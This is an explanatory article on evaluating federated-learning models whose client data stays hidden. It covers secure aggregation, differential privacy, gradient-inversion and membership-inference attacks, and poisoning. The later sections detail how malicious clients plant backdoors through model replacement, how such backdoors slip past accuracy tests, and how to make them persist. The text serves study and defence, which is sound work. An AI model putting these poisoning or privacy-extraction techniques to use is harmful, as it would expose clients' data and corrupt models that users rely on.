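# Validating a federated-learning model when the clients' data cannot be seen

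## How federated training works and what an evaluator can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, while each client's data stays where it is. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The server combines these changes into a shared global model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. By 2019, Google was using federated learning for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple was using it to recognise "Hey Siri", according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

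The evaluator, who judges whether the global model is fit for use, may be the server's operator, a member of the consortium or an outside auditor. Evaluators usually test a model by setting aside part of the data before training, running the finished model on that part and counting the errors. A federation has no pool of data from which the evaluator can set some aside. A public dataset is a poor substitute. McMahan and colleagues point out that the language of people's chat messages differs from Wikipedia's and that their phone pictures differ from typical Flickr photos, so a good score on public data may mean little for the model's users.

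Besides the final score, the evaluator lacks the checks that depend on looking at the data. Avent and colleagues note that experienced modellers look directly at their data to debug misclassifications, find outliers, label examples by hand and detect bias, and list doing the same on decentralised data among the major open problems. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a joint report by Spain's data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly concludes that nobody can compare one source of data with another or check the quality of the training data as a whole, and that even the credibility of a single source may be hard to establish. The evaluator therefore has to rely on the information that the training procedure exposes.

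### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 for a model trained on phones. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the eligible clients and sends them the current global model. A phone may be eligible only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each client then runs gradient descent on its own examples, repeatedly shifting the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. The client's update is the difference between the parameters it ends with and those it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and begins the next round.

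With wₜ for the global model in round t, Δₖ for the update of client k, nₖ for the number of examples that client holds and n for the total over the clients taking part, the rule is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

A client with twice the data gets twice the weight. The server cannot count the examples, so it has to take nₖ on trust.

Suppose the model has two parameters, currently (0.50, −0.20), and three clients take part.

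| Client | Examples | Parameters returned | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (0.90, 0.00) | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.10, 0.05) |
| B | 100 | (0.30, 0.40) | (−0.20, 0.60) | (−0.05, 0.15) |
| C | 200 | (0.60, −0.50) | (0.10, −0.30) | (0.05, −0.15) |

The last column adds up to the aggregate, (0.10, 0.05), which makes the new global model (0.60, −0.15). The contributions of B and C cancel exactly, so someone who sees only the aggregate cannot distinguish this round from one in which A made the same change and B and C made none.

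Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not always give a working model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. When the two started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original model. Federated averaging relies on this shared start, with every client in a round beginning from the same global model. But for neural networks the average can in principle be arbitrarily bad, so an evaluator cannot infer from good local models that the global model is good.

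Federated averaging remains the default aggregation rule, though newer ones exist. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen platforms from industry and academia, and all of them offer federated averaging.

### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

Federated learning uses the same algorithm across phones as across hospitals, but it leaves the evaluator in quite different positions. Training across phones is called cross-device learning. Avent and colleagues give populations of up to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, and expect 5% or more of those devices to fail or drop out before the round ends. Training across hospitals is an example of cross-silo learning, where the clients are organisations, usually fewer than a hundred (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). The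 European Union report gives the example of brain tumours, for which no single location had enough data to train a model.

In a cross-silo federation, an evaluator can ask a particular hospital to repeat a test and can compare its update this month with last month's. This is mostly impossible with phones, because the server cannot contact a specific device and each device will probably take part only once in training a given model. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), the server can reach devices only through a sampling process over which it has little control. Phones also tend to qualify for training at night, local time, so the hour of a round biases the sample towards some longitudes.

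Federated averaging assumes that clients hold the same kind of record about different people. A bank and a shop that hold different facts about the same customers need another procedure, in which they exchange intermediate results of the calculation.

Even with records of the same kind, the clients' data differ. Statisticians call data IID, for independent and identically distributed, when every example is an independent draw from one common distribution. Client data are usually non-IID, and Avent and colleagues sort the ways in which they can depart from it:

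- The inputs differ: people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.
- The labels differ in frequency: kangaroos turn up in Australia and in zoos.
- The same label looks different: a parked car in winter has snow on it only in some places.
- The same input deserves different labels: people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence or the likeliest next word.
- The amounts differ, sometimes vastly.

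Validation is awkward when clients' labels conflict. If two clients correctly give different answers to the same input, no single global model can match both, and a mediocre error rate may reflect their disagreement rather than a fault in the training.

Non-IID data also make it hard to tell an honest client from a hostile one. The updates from B and C pointed in opposite directions, yet both clients may have trained correctly. The length of an update is ambiguous too. According to the European Union report, some researchers read a large change in parameters as a sign of good data when the data are IID, while others find that the opposite may hold when they are not. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) warns that attackers can exploit the skew in non-IID data.

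Such attackers corrupt the global model by manipulating local data or updates, which is called poisoning. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays normal.

The example used here is a federation of 1,000 clients that trains a classifier with one million parameters. The server draws 100 clients at random in each round, so a given client takes part about once in ten rounds. An ordinary update has an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 1, which is a change of 0.001 per parameter if spread evenly. With equal weights, one client moves the global model by 0.01. The aggregate of all 100 updates would have a norm of 1 if they all pointed the same way and 0.1 if they were all perpendicular to one another. This federation is larger than most cross-silo ones and far smaller than a fleet of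 phones, but 100 clients per round is realistic for either an app or a big consortium.

### Secure aggregation

A single update can reveal some of the data behind it, so many designs hide individual updates from the server. The server needs only their sum to compute the average, and a secure aggregation protocol gives it only that sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known protocol.

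Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to the value it sends and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the server adds up the values. The arithmetic is modular, so with a modulus of 1,000, the count returns to 0 after 999, and −20 becomes 980.

In the three-client example, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before sending it. For the first parameter, this gives 40 for A, −20 for B and 20 for C. Let the masks be 317 for the pair A and B, 854 for A and C, and 529 for B and C.

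| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +317 + 854 | 211 |
| B | 980 (that is, −20) | −317 + 529 | 192 |
| C | 20 | −854 − 529 | 637 |

The server adds 211, 192 and 637 to get 1,040, then reduces it modulo 1,000 to 40, which is the true sum. Each value sent looks, on its own, like a random draw from 0 to 999. The clients send their example counts in the same way, under fresh masks. The counts add up to 400, and 40 divided by 400 gives the 0.10 in the earlier table. A real update has a million entries, so each pair of clients needs a million masks. The pair agrees only on a short seed, which both clients expand into the same million pseudorandom numbers.

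The scheme fails if a client drops out. Suppose C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection. The server holds 211 + 192 = 403, but the true sum of A's and B's values is 20. The extra 383 comes from the masks meant to cancel with C's (854 + 529, less 1,000). To remove it, the server needs those masks without C's help. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split the secret key used to generate its masks into shares and give them to the other clients at the start. Any group of clients above a set threshold can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing from its shares.

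This repair creates a new vulnerability, because C may only have been slow. If its 637 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can add 854 and 529 back, obtain 2,020 and read off C's private value, 20. A dishonest server could do the same by falsely reporting that C had dropped out. To prevent this, each client adds one more mask that belongs to it alone and distributes shares of that mask too. The other clients release the shares that rebuild a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or the shares that rebuild its own mask if it did not, but never both. If C's own mask is 448, its late message is 85, and the same addition gives the server 468, which does not reveal C's value.

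When fewer clients than the threshold remain, the protocol aborts and the round is lost. In the running example, a 5% dropout rate removes five clients a round, which a sensible threshold allows for. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) reviews later schemes, many of which still combine masks with secret sharing, and finds that several tolerate only a limited number of dropouts. The added traffic is moderate. For 1,024 clients and vectors of about a million entries, Bonawitz and colleagues report 1.73 times the communication of sending the data in the clear.

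Secure aggregation makes the evaluator's job harder because its masks hide malicious updates as well as honest ones. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that a server without its own validation data will have difficulty detecting a malicious update by simply testing the model. Whether an evaluator faces this problem depends on the platform. Four of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer secure aggregation, though some of the others offer related cryptographic tools.

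### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server still receives the sum of the updates, and everyone who uses the finished model has access to it. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single client from the sum or the model. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset.

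The definition compares two federations, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks all the records of one client. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must lie. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

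Suppose δ is zero and an observer tests the published model for signs that a certain phone took part. The test gives a false positive 10% of the time when the phone did not. With ε = 0.1, the test can come out positive at most 11% of the time when the phone did take part, so a positive result is almost no evidence that it did. With ε = 1, the limit is 27%. With ε = 5, the formula gives a limit above 100%, and the test may be nearly conclusive.

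To obtain the guarantee, designers usually shorten every update that exceeds a norm bound and then add random noise. In the running example, a bound of 1 means that one client can shift the sum of the 100 updates by at most 1, so the noise must be large enough to hide a shift of that size. If the server adds the noise, the clients must trust it. They can avoid this by each adding enough noise to protect their own update, but accuracy then suffers badly unless the number of clients is very large; Avent and colleagues mention a deployment at Snap with up to a billion reports. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each client adds a little noise and only the sum has enough to provide the guarantee.

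If a federated model is trained with differential privacy, its evaluator examines parameters that contain deliberately added noise. The privacy guarantee does not help the evaluator judge the model's quality, since a model can satisfy it and still classify badly.

### Levels of access

Which checks are possible depends on how much of this process the evaluator may observe.

| Access | In the running example | Checks it allows |
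|---|---|---|
| Final parameters only | One list of a million numbers | Run the model on the evaluator's own inputs; look for irregularities in the parameters |
| Sequence of global models | One such list per round | Recover each round's aggregate; trace sudden changes to a round |
| Sums over groups of clients | For instance ten sums a round, each over ten clients | Compare groups; narrow a problem down to one of them |
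| Individual updates | 100 lists per round | Compare clients; reject suspicious updates before averaging |
| Test results from clients | Error counts on the clients' own data | Estimate accuracy on real data |

An outside auditor typically gets the final parameters, as does anyone who takes full control of a device on which the model runs. The engineers who run the training often keep the whole sequence of global models. They can recover the aggregate of the three-client round by subtracting (0.50, −0.20) from (0.60, −0.15), even if secure aggregation hid every update in it. A client that takes part in two successive rounds can do the same subtraction.

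Sums over groups of clients are a compromise, and the federation has to plan for them in advance by running secure aggregation separately within each group. Smaller groups let an evaluator locate a fault more precisely but protect each member less. A server receives individual updates only if it doesn't use secure aggregation. An evaluator who has those updates, the starting model and the aggregation weights can reconstruct everything above individual updates in the table.

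Test results do not fit on this scale, because an evaluator may have them without seeing any parameters, or may see every update but have no test results. In federated evaluation, the server sends the global model to clients, preferably ones that took no part in the training, and they run it on their own data and return the scores. These scores are the only item in the table that measures the model on the data it is meant for, but they are only as reliable as the clients who report them.

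The designers of these systems have good reason to grant as little access as they can. Avent and colleagues describe an ideal in which an analyst who only has to decide whether a quality metric passes a threshold would learn only yes or no, and would see neither the data nor the parameters. This check would catch a model that performs badly overall, but a backdoored model would pass because its accuracy on ordinary inputs is normal.

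## What updates and their sums reveal about private data

Federated systems restrict inspection because anyone who holds a client's update can sometimes work out the data behind it. Researchers call this gradient inversion. A gradient lists how fast the error changes as each parameter changes, and after a single training step the update is the gradient multiplied by a constant. Most studies assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses whatever it receives. An evaluator with access to individual updates could run the same analysis.

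### Recovering an example by division

The simplest case is a linear layer with a bias. Each neuron outputs y = w · x + b, where x is the input, w is the neuron's weights and b is its bias. Let s be the rate at which the error changes with y. By the chain rule, the gradient is s · x for the weights and s for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input x.

Suppose the inputs are three-pixel images. The first has brightness values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, with s = 0.2, and the second has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, with s = 0.6.

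| Client trains on | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | (0.04, 0.18, 0.10) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |
| Second image | (0.36, 0.06, 0.30) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Both in one batch | (0.40, 0.24, 0.40) | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.5) |

With one image, the server recovers every pixel exactly. The calculation doesn't require s or the size of the training step, because both cancel in the division. With two images, the server recovers only a blend of one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second.

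Exact recovery therefore requires a neuron that only one example activates, as *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. The neuron's layer must also come first in the network, or the quotient is an intermediate result instead of the image. According to *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an honest-but-curious server can use this kind of algebra only on a single image and a shallow model.

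A malicious server can do far better by adding a layer at the front of the model that sorts images by a property such as brightness, so that most images have their own neuron. With 1,000 such neurons, Guo and colleagues exactly recovered 60 images from a batch of 64 small ones. However, clients can notice the unusual layer, and Guo and colleagues advise them to check the model before training on it.

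### Reconstruction by optimisation

When division fails, the server can search for data that would have produced the update it received. It starts with an image of random noise, computes the gradient which that image would give on the current global model, and compares this with the client's gradient. It then adjusts the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch and repeats the process thousands of times; Guo and colleagues used 24,000 repetitions. A common version of the attack looks for the image x that minimises

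1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ · TV(x)

Here g* is the client's gradient, g(x) is the gradient from the guessed image, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term penalises speckled images, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The server can usually infer the labels from the gradient beforehand.

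Early demonstrations of this attack produced recognisable photographs, but recent systematic studies found that it works only under fairly narrow conditions. One condition is a small batch. Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixels. A rising upper limit does not prove that the error itself rises, and the derivation assumes a smoother problem than a deep network presents, but their experiments show the same trend. Repeated labels within a batch also make reconstructions less accurate. On batches of four small images, the reconstructions scored 0.74 for structural similarity (1 means identical) when all the labels differed and 0.41 when all four labels were the same.

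Local training usually makes the attack harder too, because the server sees only the total of many steps. A client with 600 examples that trains in batches of 10 for five passes takes 300 steps. Du and colleagues prove that reconstruction gets harder as the number of steps grows. When Guo and colleagues attacked updates from federated averaging, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 if the server knew the client's training settings and could simulate them exactly, and from 0.13 to 0.23 if it treated the update as a single gradient. In the exact simulations, larger batches helped the attacker, probably because they meant fewer steps on the same data.

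More local training steps do not always protect the client, though. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked image models that clients had fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Each client held 16 small images and took between two and eight steps. One attack, which combined an image generator with additional spatial cues, kept improving as clients took more steps. A federation therefore shouldn't rely on local training alone to protect client data, especially with low-resolution images.

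Du and colleagues found that inversion works only early in training. Guo and colleagues observe that a well-trained model gives similar gradients for different images, which makes the images hard to tell apart. An evaluator inspecting individual updates would therefore expose clients least by choosing updates from late rounds.

Small details of a model's architecture can determine whether an attack recovers private images from an update. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, that differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after each convolution. The attack recovered meaningful structure only when normalisation came first. The study also tested five modern classifiers on full-size photographs, with one image per update and the labels known. Only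 Swin-T leaked a partial likeness, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. The attack failed completely on three object detectors under ordinary training.

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly. To check this, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For the three detectors, the best random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of comparisons, so a search starting from noise had almost nothing to guide it towards that image. Passing the test does not show that an attack is possible, and the test could not distinguish vulnerable from resistant models on full-size photographs.

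An attack's success also depends heavily on what else the attacker knows. Some networks keep running averages of the values inside each layer, and clients may return these with their updates. With the usual setting, the returned average is nine tenths of the server's figure plus one tenth of the average for the client's batch. If the server sent 2.0 and received 2.3, the average for the client's batch was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to strengthen their attack. Du and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker knows such averages, the client's training settings or the distribution of its data, since clients need not disclose them.

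Attackers can also use a pretrained image generator, but then it is harder to tell what in the resulting pictures came from the client. In one such attack, Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and still got plausible pictures of the right kind, because the attack already had the labels. These pictures do not reveal the client's photographs, but a label can itself be sensitive, for instance when it records a purchase.

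An attacker is unlikely to reconstruct training images from a large modern image model whose clients train on many pictures for many steps. The evidence is weaker for other federations. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting, excluded attacks that use learned generators, and warn that the small networks and low resolutions common in medical imaging resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. The classifier in the running example, with one million parameters, is also small by current standards.

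### Membership inference on a sum

Secure aggregation stops the server from seeing individual updates, which most inversion attacks need. The sum can still help an attacker with the narrower task of membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person or record contributed to it. *DeSIA* (2025) sets this up as a game for published statistics. A defender tosses a coin to decide whether to leave out the target or someone else, then releases the statistics, and the attacker guesses who was left out. If the statistics reveal nothing about the target, the attacker is right half the time.

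*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar game on federated averaging. The server is given two possible updates from one client and has to determine, from the sum alone, which one the client sent. The sums covered 60, 70 or 90 clients in the first round of training. On census records, with a model of only 210 parameters, the server could get both its false positive and false negative rates down to 0.5%. On handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters, it did even better. Going from 60 clients to 90 made little difference.

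The server can detect a suspected update in the sum because an update has so many entries. In the running example, one client's update changes each parameter by about 0.001. If the other 99 updates are independent, their sum changes each parameter by about 0.01, so the client's contribution is too small to detect in any single parameter. But the server can multiply the sum, entry by entry, by the suspected update and add up the million products. The suspected update adds 1 to this total if it is in the sum and nothing if it is not. The other 99 point in random directions and typically shift the total by only about 0.01, so the signal is about 100 times the noise. With d parameters and n other clients, this ratio is √(d/n), so hiding one client in this example would take about a million others.

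Real updates overlap more than random ones, which raises the noise in the directions they share. Ngo and colleagues corrected for this with statistics from 25,000 simulated updates. For a million parameters, the full table of correlations would have a trillion entries, so an attacker would have to approximate it. Ngo and colleagues also chose the pair of updates that was easiest to tell apart among thousands of candidates. Their result shows that secure aggregation does not guarantee privacy, but it does not show that a server can recover unknown data from a sum.

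Adding more clients helps on average. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) explains that the sum carries less information about each client as the number of clients grows. The same paper gives an example in which two possible updates from a fourth client remain distinguishable after the other three clients' updates have been added. This can happen when a client changes parameters that the others leave unchanged, for example because only one phone's owner uses a certain word. A sum therefore gives the least protection to clients with unusual data, who are common in a non-IID federation.

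Publishing only the finished result can still reveal private data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes that secure aggregation hides the messages between institutions but does not limit what the released result reveals about a donor. Its leakage test relies on the fact that donors whose data shaped the result tend to fit it more closely than other people do.

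### Subtracting one sum from another

Two sums that differ by one client reveal that client's update exactly. In the three-client example, the clients sent 40, −20 and 20 for the first parameter, and the server could recover only the total, 40. If the federation repeated the protocol without C, the server would get 20, and the difference between the totals, 20, would be C's private value.

An evaluator could cause this leak with a reasonable request, such as recomputing the sum with each of 100 clients left out in turn to find out which one is damaging the model. Those 100 extra sums would reveal all 100 updates. Letting an evaluator freely choose overlapping groups creates the same problem, so a federation that releases group sums should fix the groups in advance and refuse requests that isolate one member.

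In ordinary training, the sums come from different rounds and a client's update changes between rounds, so subtracting one sum from another gives only a rough answer. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, showed that a server can still combine many rounds. The server knows who took part in each round, so each one supplies an equation whose unknowns are the clients' typical contributions. The running example has 1,000 unknowns for each quantity of interest, and solving for them without further assumptions takes at least 1,000 rounds, well within the normal length of training. Kerkouche and colleagues reduce each update to a few numbers that indicate the property they are testing for, such as whether the client holds a certain record, and solve for those numbers instead of the whole update.

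They also used the method to identify clients that were poisoning the model, even though secure aggregation hid every update. This might help an evaluator, but it exploits the same leak that exposes honest clients. The method needs clients that return repeatedly, so it suits a group of hospitals much better than a large fleet of phones. A dishonest server does not have to wait for many rounds. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that the server can isolate one client's update by sending the other clients doctored models that produce updates of zero.

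### What differential privacy adds and what it costs

Differential privacy limits all these attacks, as well as any not yet invented. The server in the experiment by Ngo and colleagues correctly identified the update 99.5% of the time, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no test with that false positive rate could succeed more than 1.4% of the time. If δ is zero, the attack's success means that secure aggregation alone corresponds to an ε of at least 5.3.

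In the running example, the noise needed for differential privacy is much larger than the average update. Suppose the federation clips every update to a norm of 1 and wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for a single round. The exact formula for Gaussian noise, which Ngo and colleagues extend from work by Balle and Wang, then requires a standard deviation of about 3.7 in every parameter of the sum. Dividing the sum by 100 clients reduces this to 0.037 per parameter, compared with about 0.001 for an ordinary update. Across a million parameters, the noise in the average has a norm of about 37, while the average of the updates has a norm of at most 1.

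| Clients per round | Norm of the noise in the average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 |

These figures overstate the damage in one respect, because random noise partly cancels over many rounds while useful changes add up. However, each additional round weakens the privacy guarantee. Choosing the clients at random and keeping the choice secret reduces the noise required. Training fewer parameters also reduces the total noise. With 10,000 parameters instead of a million, the noise for 100 clients would have a norm of 3.7.

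The table shows why differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy less with a fleet of phones than with a consortium of companies. Kerkouche and colleagues report that many companies are reluctant to use it because it can severely reduce accuracy, especially when too few companies train together to offset the noise it adds.

If the 100 clients share the noise under secure aggregation, each needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.37, because independent noise adds up to √100 × 0.37 = 3.7 in the sum. Without secure aggregation, each client would have to add the full 3.7, and the sum would contain ten times as much noise. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) extends the privacy accounting for shared noise to clients that take several local steps.

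Simpler measures can stop reconstruction, though they offer no guarantee. Du and colleagues found that simple processing of the gradients, such as coarse rounding, defeated even the best inversion attacks they tested while preserving accuracy. But an update that can no longer be used to reconstruct an image may still reveal whether a particular record was in the training data.

Differential privacy restricts honest evaluators as well as attackers. The guarantee applies to every test on the protected output, so an evaluator who sees only that output cannot reliably tell whether any one client, honest or malicious, took part.

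### What data-protection authorities say

The joint report by Spanish and European Union authorities says that nobody should assume the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous, even though the raw records stay with the clients. It calls for a technical and legal analysis of each case.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a similar position on AI models in general in its Opinion 28/2024. Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's Opinion on data protection in AI models* reports that the Board does not consider models trained on personal data always anonymous and asks authorities to decide case by case. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models* gives the two conditions for calling a model anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly,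 the people whose data went into the model, and very unlikely that anyone could extract their personal data from it. Failed reconstruction attacks are evidence mainly for the second condition. Membership inference bears on the first, so a federation that has tested only for reconstruction has left the first condition largely untested.

In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, concluded in 2023 that the local model weights might contain sensitive information and that another participant might be able to reconstruct it, though not easily. The project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues think such decisions are only as good as the risk assessments behind them, but their experiments used images, while the Swedish project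 used tables of patient data. They add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the parties assess the specific risks.

Whether evaluators may inspect a model or its updates is partly a legal question. If updates count as personal data, passing them to an outside auditor is processing under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and needs a legal basis. Handing over individual updates is hardest to justify when the auditor could answer the same question with a sum of updates or a test score.

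### Exposure at each level of access

| Access | What it can expose | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Final parameters only | Whether a person's data contributed; sometimes fragments of the data | Differential privacy during training |
| Sequence of global models | The aggregate of every round; facts about single clients if the observer knows who took part | Noise in every round; few people with access to intermediate models |
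| Sums over groups of clients | Membership; a whole update if two sums differ by one client | Large, fixed groups that do not overlap; noise |
| Individual updates | Membership; training examples if batches are small and local steps few | Secure aggregation, or noise added by each client |
| Test results from clients | Facts about a client's data, especially if it tests on few examples | Release of totals over many clients only |

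## How a few malicious clients can corrupt the average

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server cannot trace an abnormal one to a client. An attacker who controls one client can influence the average without breaking into the server.

### What attackers want and what they manipulate

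Untargeted poisoning makes the global model less accurate on inputs of every kind. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a feature, such as racing stripes on a car, and makes the model give every input with that feature a chosen label, such as "bird". The feature may occur naturally, or the attacker may have to add one, such as a pattern of pixels. Some attacks fall between these two types and make the model mistake one whole class for another.

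Untargeted poisoning is hard to detect unless the evaluator knows how accurate the model should have been. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a provider whose model would have reached 85% accuracy without an attack. If the attacked model reaches only 78% to 82%, the provider may believe that this is the best possible score, because it has no reliable benchmark for its application.

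Attackers can pursue any of these aims by manipulating either data or updates. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples or labels on a device and lets the normal software train on them. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and can send any numbers as the update. Data poisoning is weaker because the update must still result from training on some data. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to x is always 0 or 1. An attacker who edits the update can submit a slope of 50, which no data could produce.

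Model poisoning requires much deeper access to the device than data poisoning, so an attacker can probably do it on fewer clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, from surveys and discussions with experts, that attackers could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of phones and the updates of up to 0.01%.

Data-poisoning attacks continue to improve. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) generated mislabelled images that train an industrial inspection model to mistake one class for another. They report that the attack lowers ordinary accuracy by less than 8.87%. An evaluator who knew the normal score would notice a drop near that limit, and a breakdown of errors by class should expose the attack even if the drop were smaller.

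### One client's leverage

Suppose the server weights all 100 clients equally and one of them is malicious. If the 99 honest updates add up to h and the malicious client sends a, the new global model is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (h + a) / 100

To replace the global model wₜ with another model X, the attacker would have to send a = 100 · (X − wₜ) − h, where h is the sum of the honest updates. The attacker does not know h, but late in training the honest updates largely cancel. If they are perpendicular to one another, they shift the average by only about 0.1, so an attacker who ignores h lands about 0.1 away from X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack model replacement. If X is at distance 1 from the current model, about as far as ordinary local training moves it, the malicious update has length 100.

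With a norm bound of 1, one client can move the average by at most 0.01 per round, so it needs at least 100 rounds to move it by 1, even if the honest clients' updates never counteract the change. If the client participates in one round in ten, as in the running example, this would take about 1,000 rounds of training.

| Malicious updates in the round | Length of each | Largest shift of the average |
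|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

As the third row shows, a norm bound does not stop a large group of clients from shifting the average when their updates all point in the same direction. Twenty such clients shift it by 0.2, while the other 80 shift it by only 0.09 if their updates are perpendicular to one another.

Since the server doesn't verify how many examples each client holds, a malicious client can also gain influence by overstating its count. If 99 honest clients hold 100 examples each and the malicious client reports 9,900, it gets half the total weight. Its update can then shift the average by half the norm bound without exceeding that bound, so the server has to cap the weights as well.

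Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on an image classifier and a next-word predictor. One malicious client in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data alone failed in the same test. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of clients malicious worked as well on images as data poisoning with 20%. For the word predictor, trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, model replacement reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 malicious clients, while data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many. The image results were measured on altered copies of only three test photographs per backdoor, so they may not hold for very different pictures.

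The same experiments confirm that a group of malicious clients can still corrupt the average when each client's update is bounded. With clipping and added noise, some backdoors still worked when 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop them also made the word predictor much less accurate.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test averages over ordinary inputs, and a backdoor affects hardly any of them. CIFAR-10, the collection of 60,000 small photographs that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, contains 30 green cars. A model that labelled all 30 as birds would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on the whole collection. On a test set of 10,000 images, a score of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points, six times that loss. If only the attacker has the object or pattern that triggers the backdoor, the test score does not change.

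The attacker can keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs by mixing correctly labelled examples with the backdoored ones during training. Large networks have enough spare capacity to learn both. Even when Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoor sentences at once, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1%.

Testing the model on clients' own data does not reliably reveal a backdoor, because honest clients rarely hold inputs that contain the trigger. Researchers can measure the attack success rate only because they planted the backdoor themselves and know which inputs to try.

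### Why some backdoors fade and others persist

After the attacker stops, honest clients continue training and may undo the damage. If their training reverses 1% of the malicious change per round, 37% of the change remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. But gradient descent corrects a parameter only if the correction reduces the error on a client's own examples. If no honest client has examples related to the backdoor, further training will not correct it.

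This would explain why some of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors lasted longer than others. Their backdoor for cars in front of striped walls outlasted the one for green cars, which they think resemble honest clients' pictures more closely. In the word predictor, backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner than those with rare ones. Word embeddings, the numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of that model, and clients updated only the embeddings of words in their own data. A rare trigger therefore depended on embeddings that honest clients seldom changed.

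A backdoor tends to last much longer if attackers plant it near the end of training. Early on, honest clients' updates are large and point in similar directions, so they soon overwrite a backdoor. Near the end, those updates mostly cancel out when averaged.

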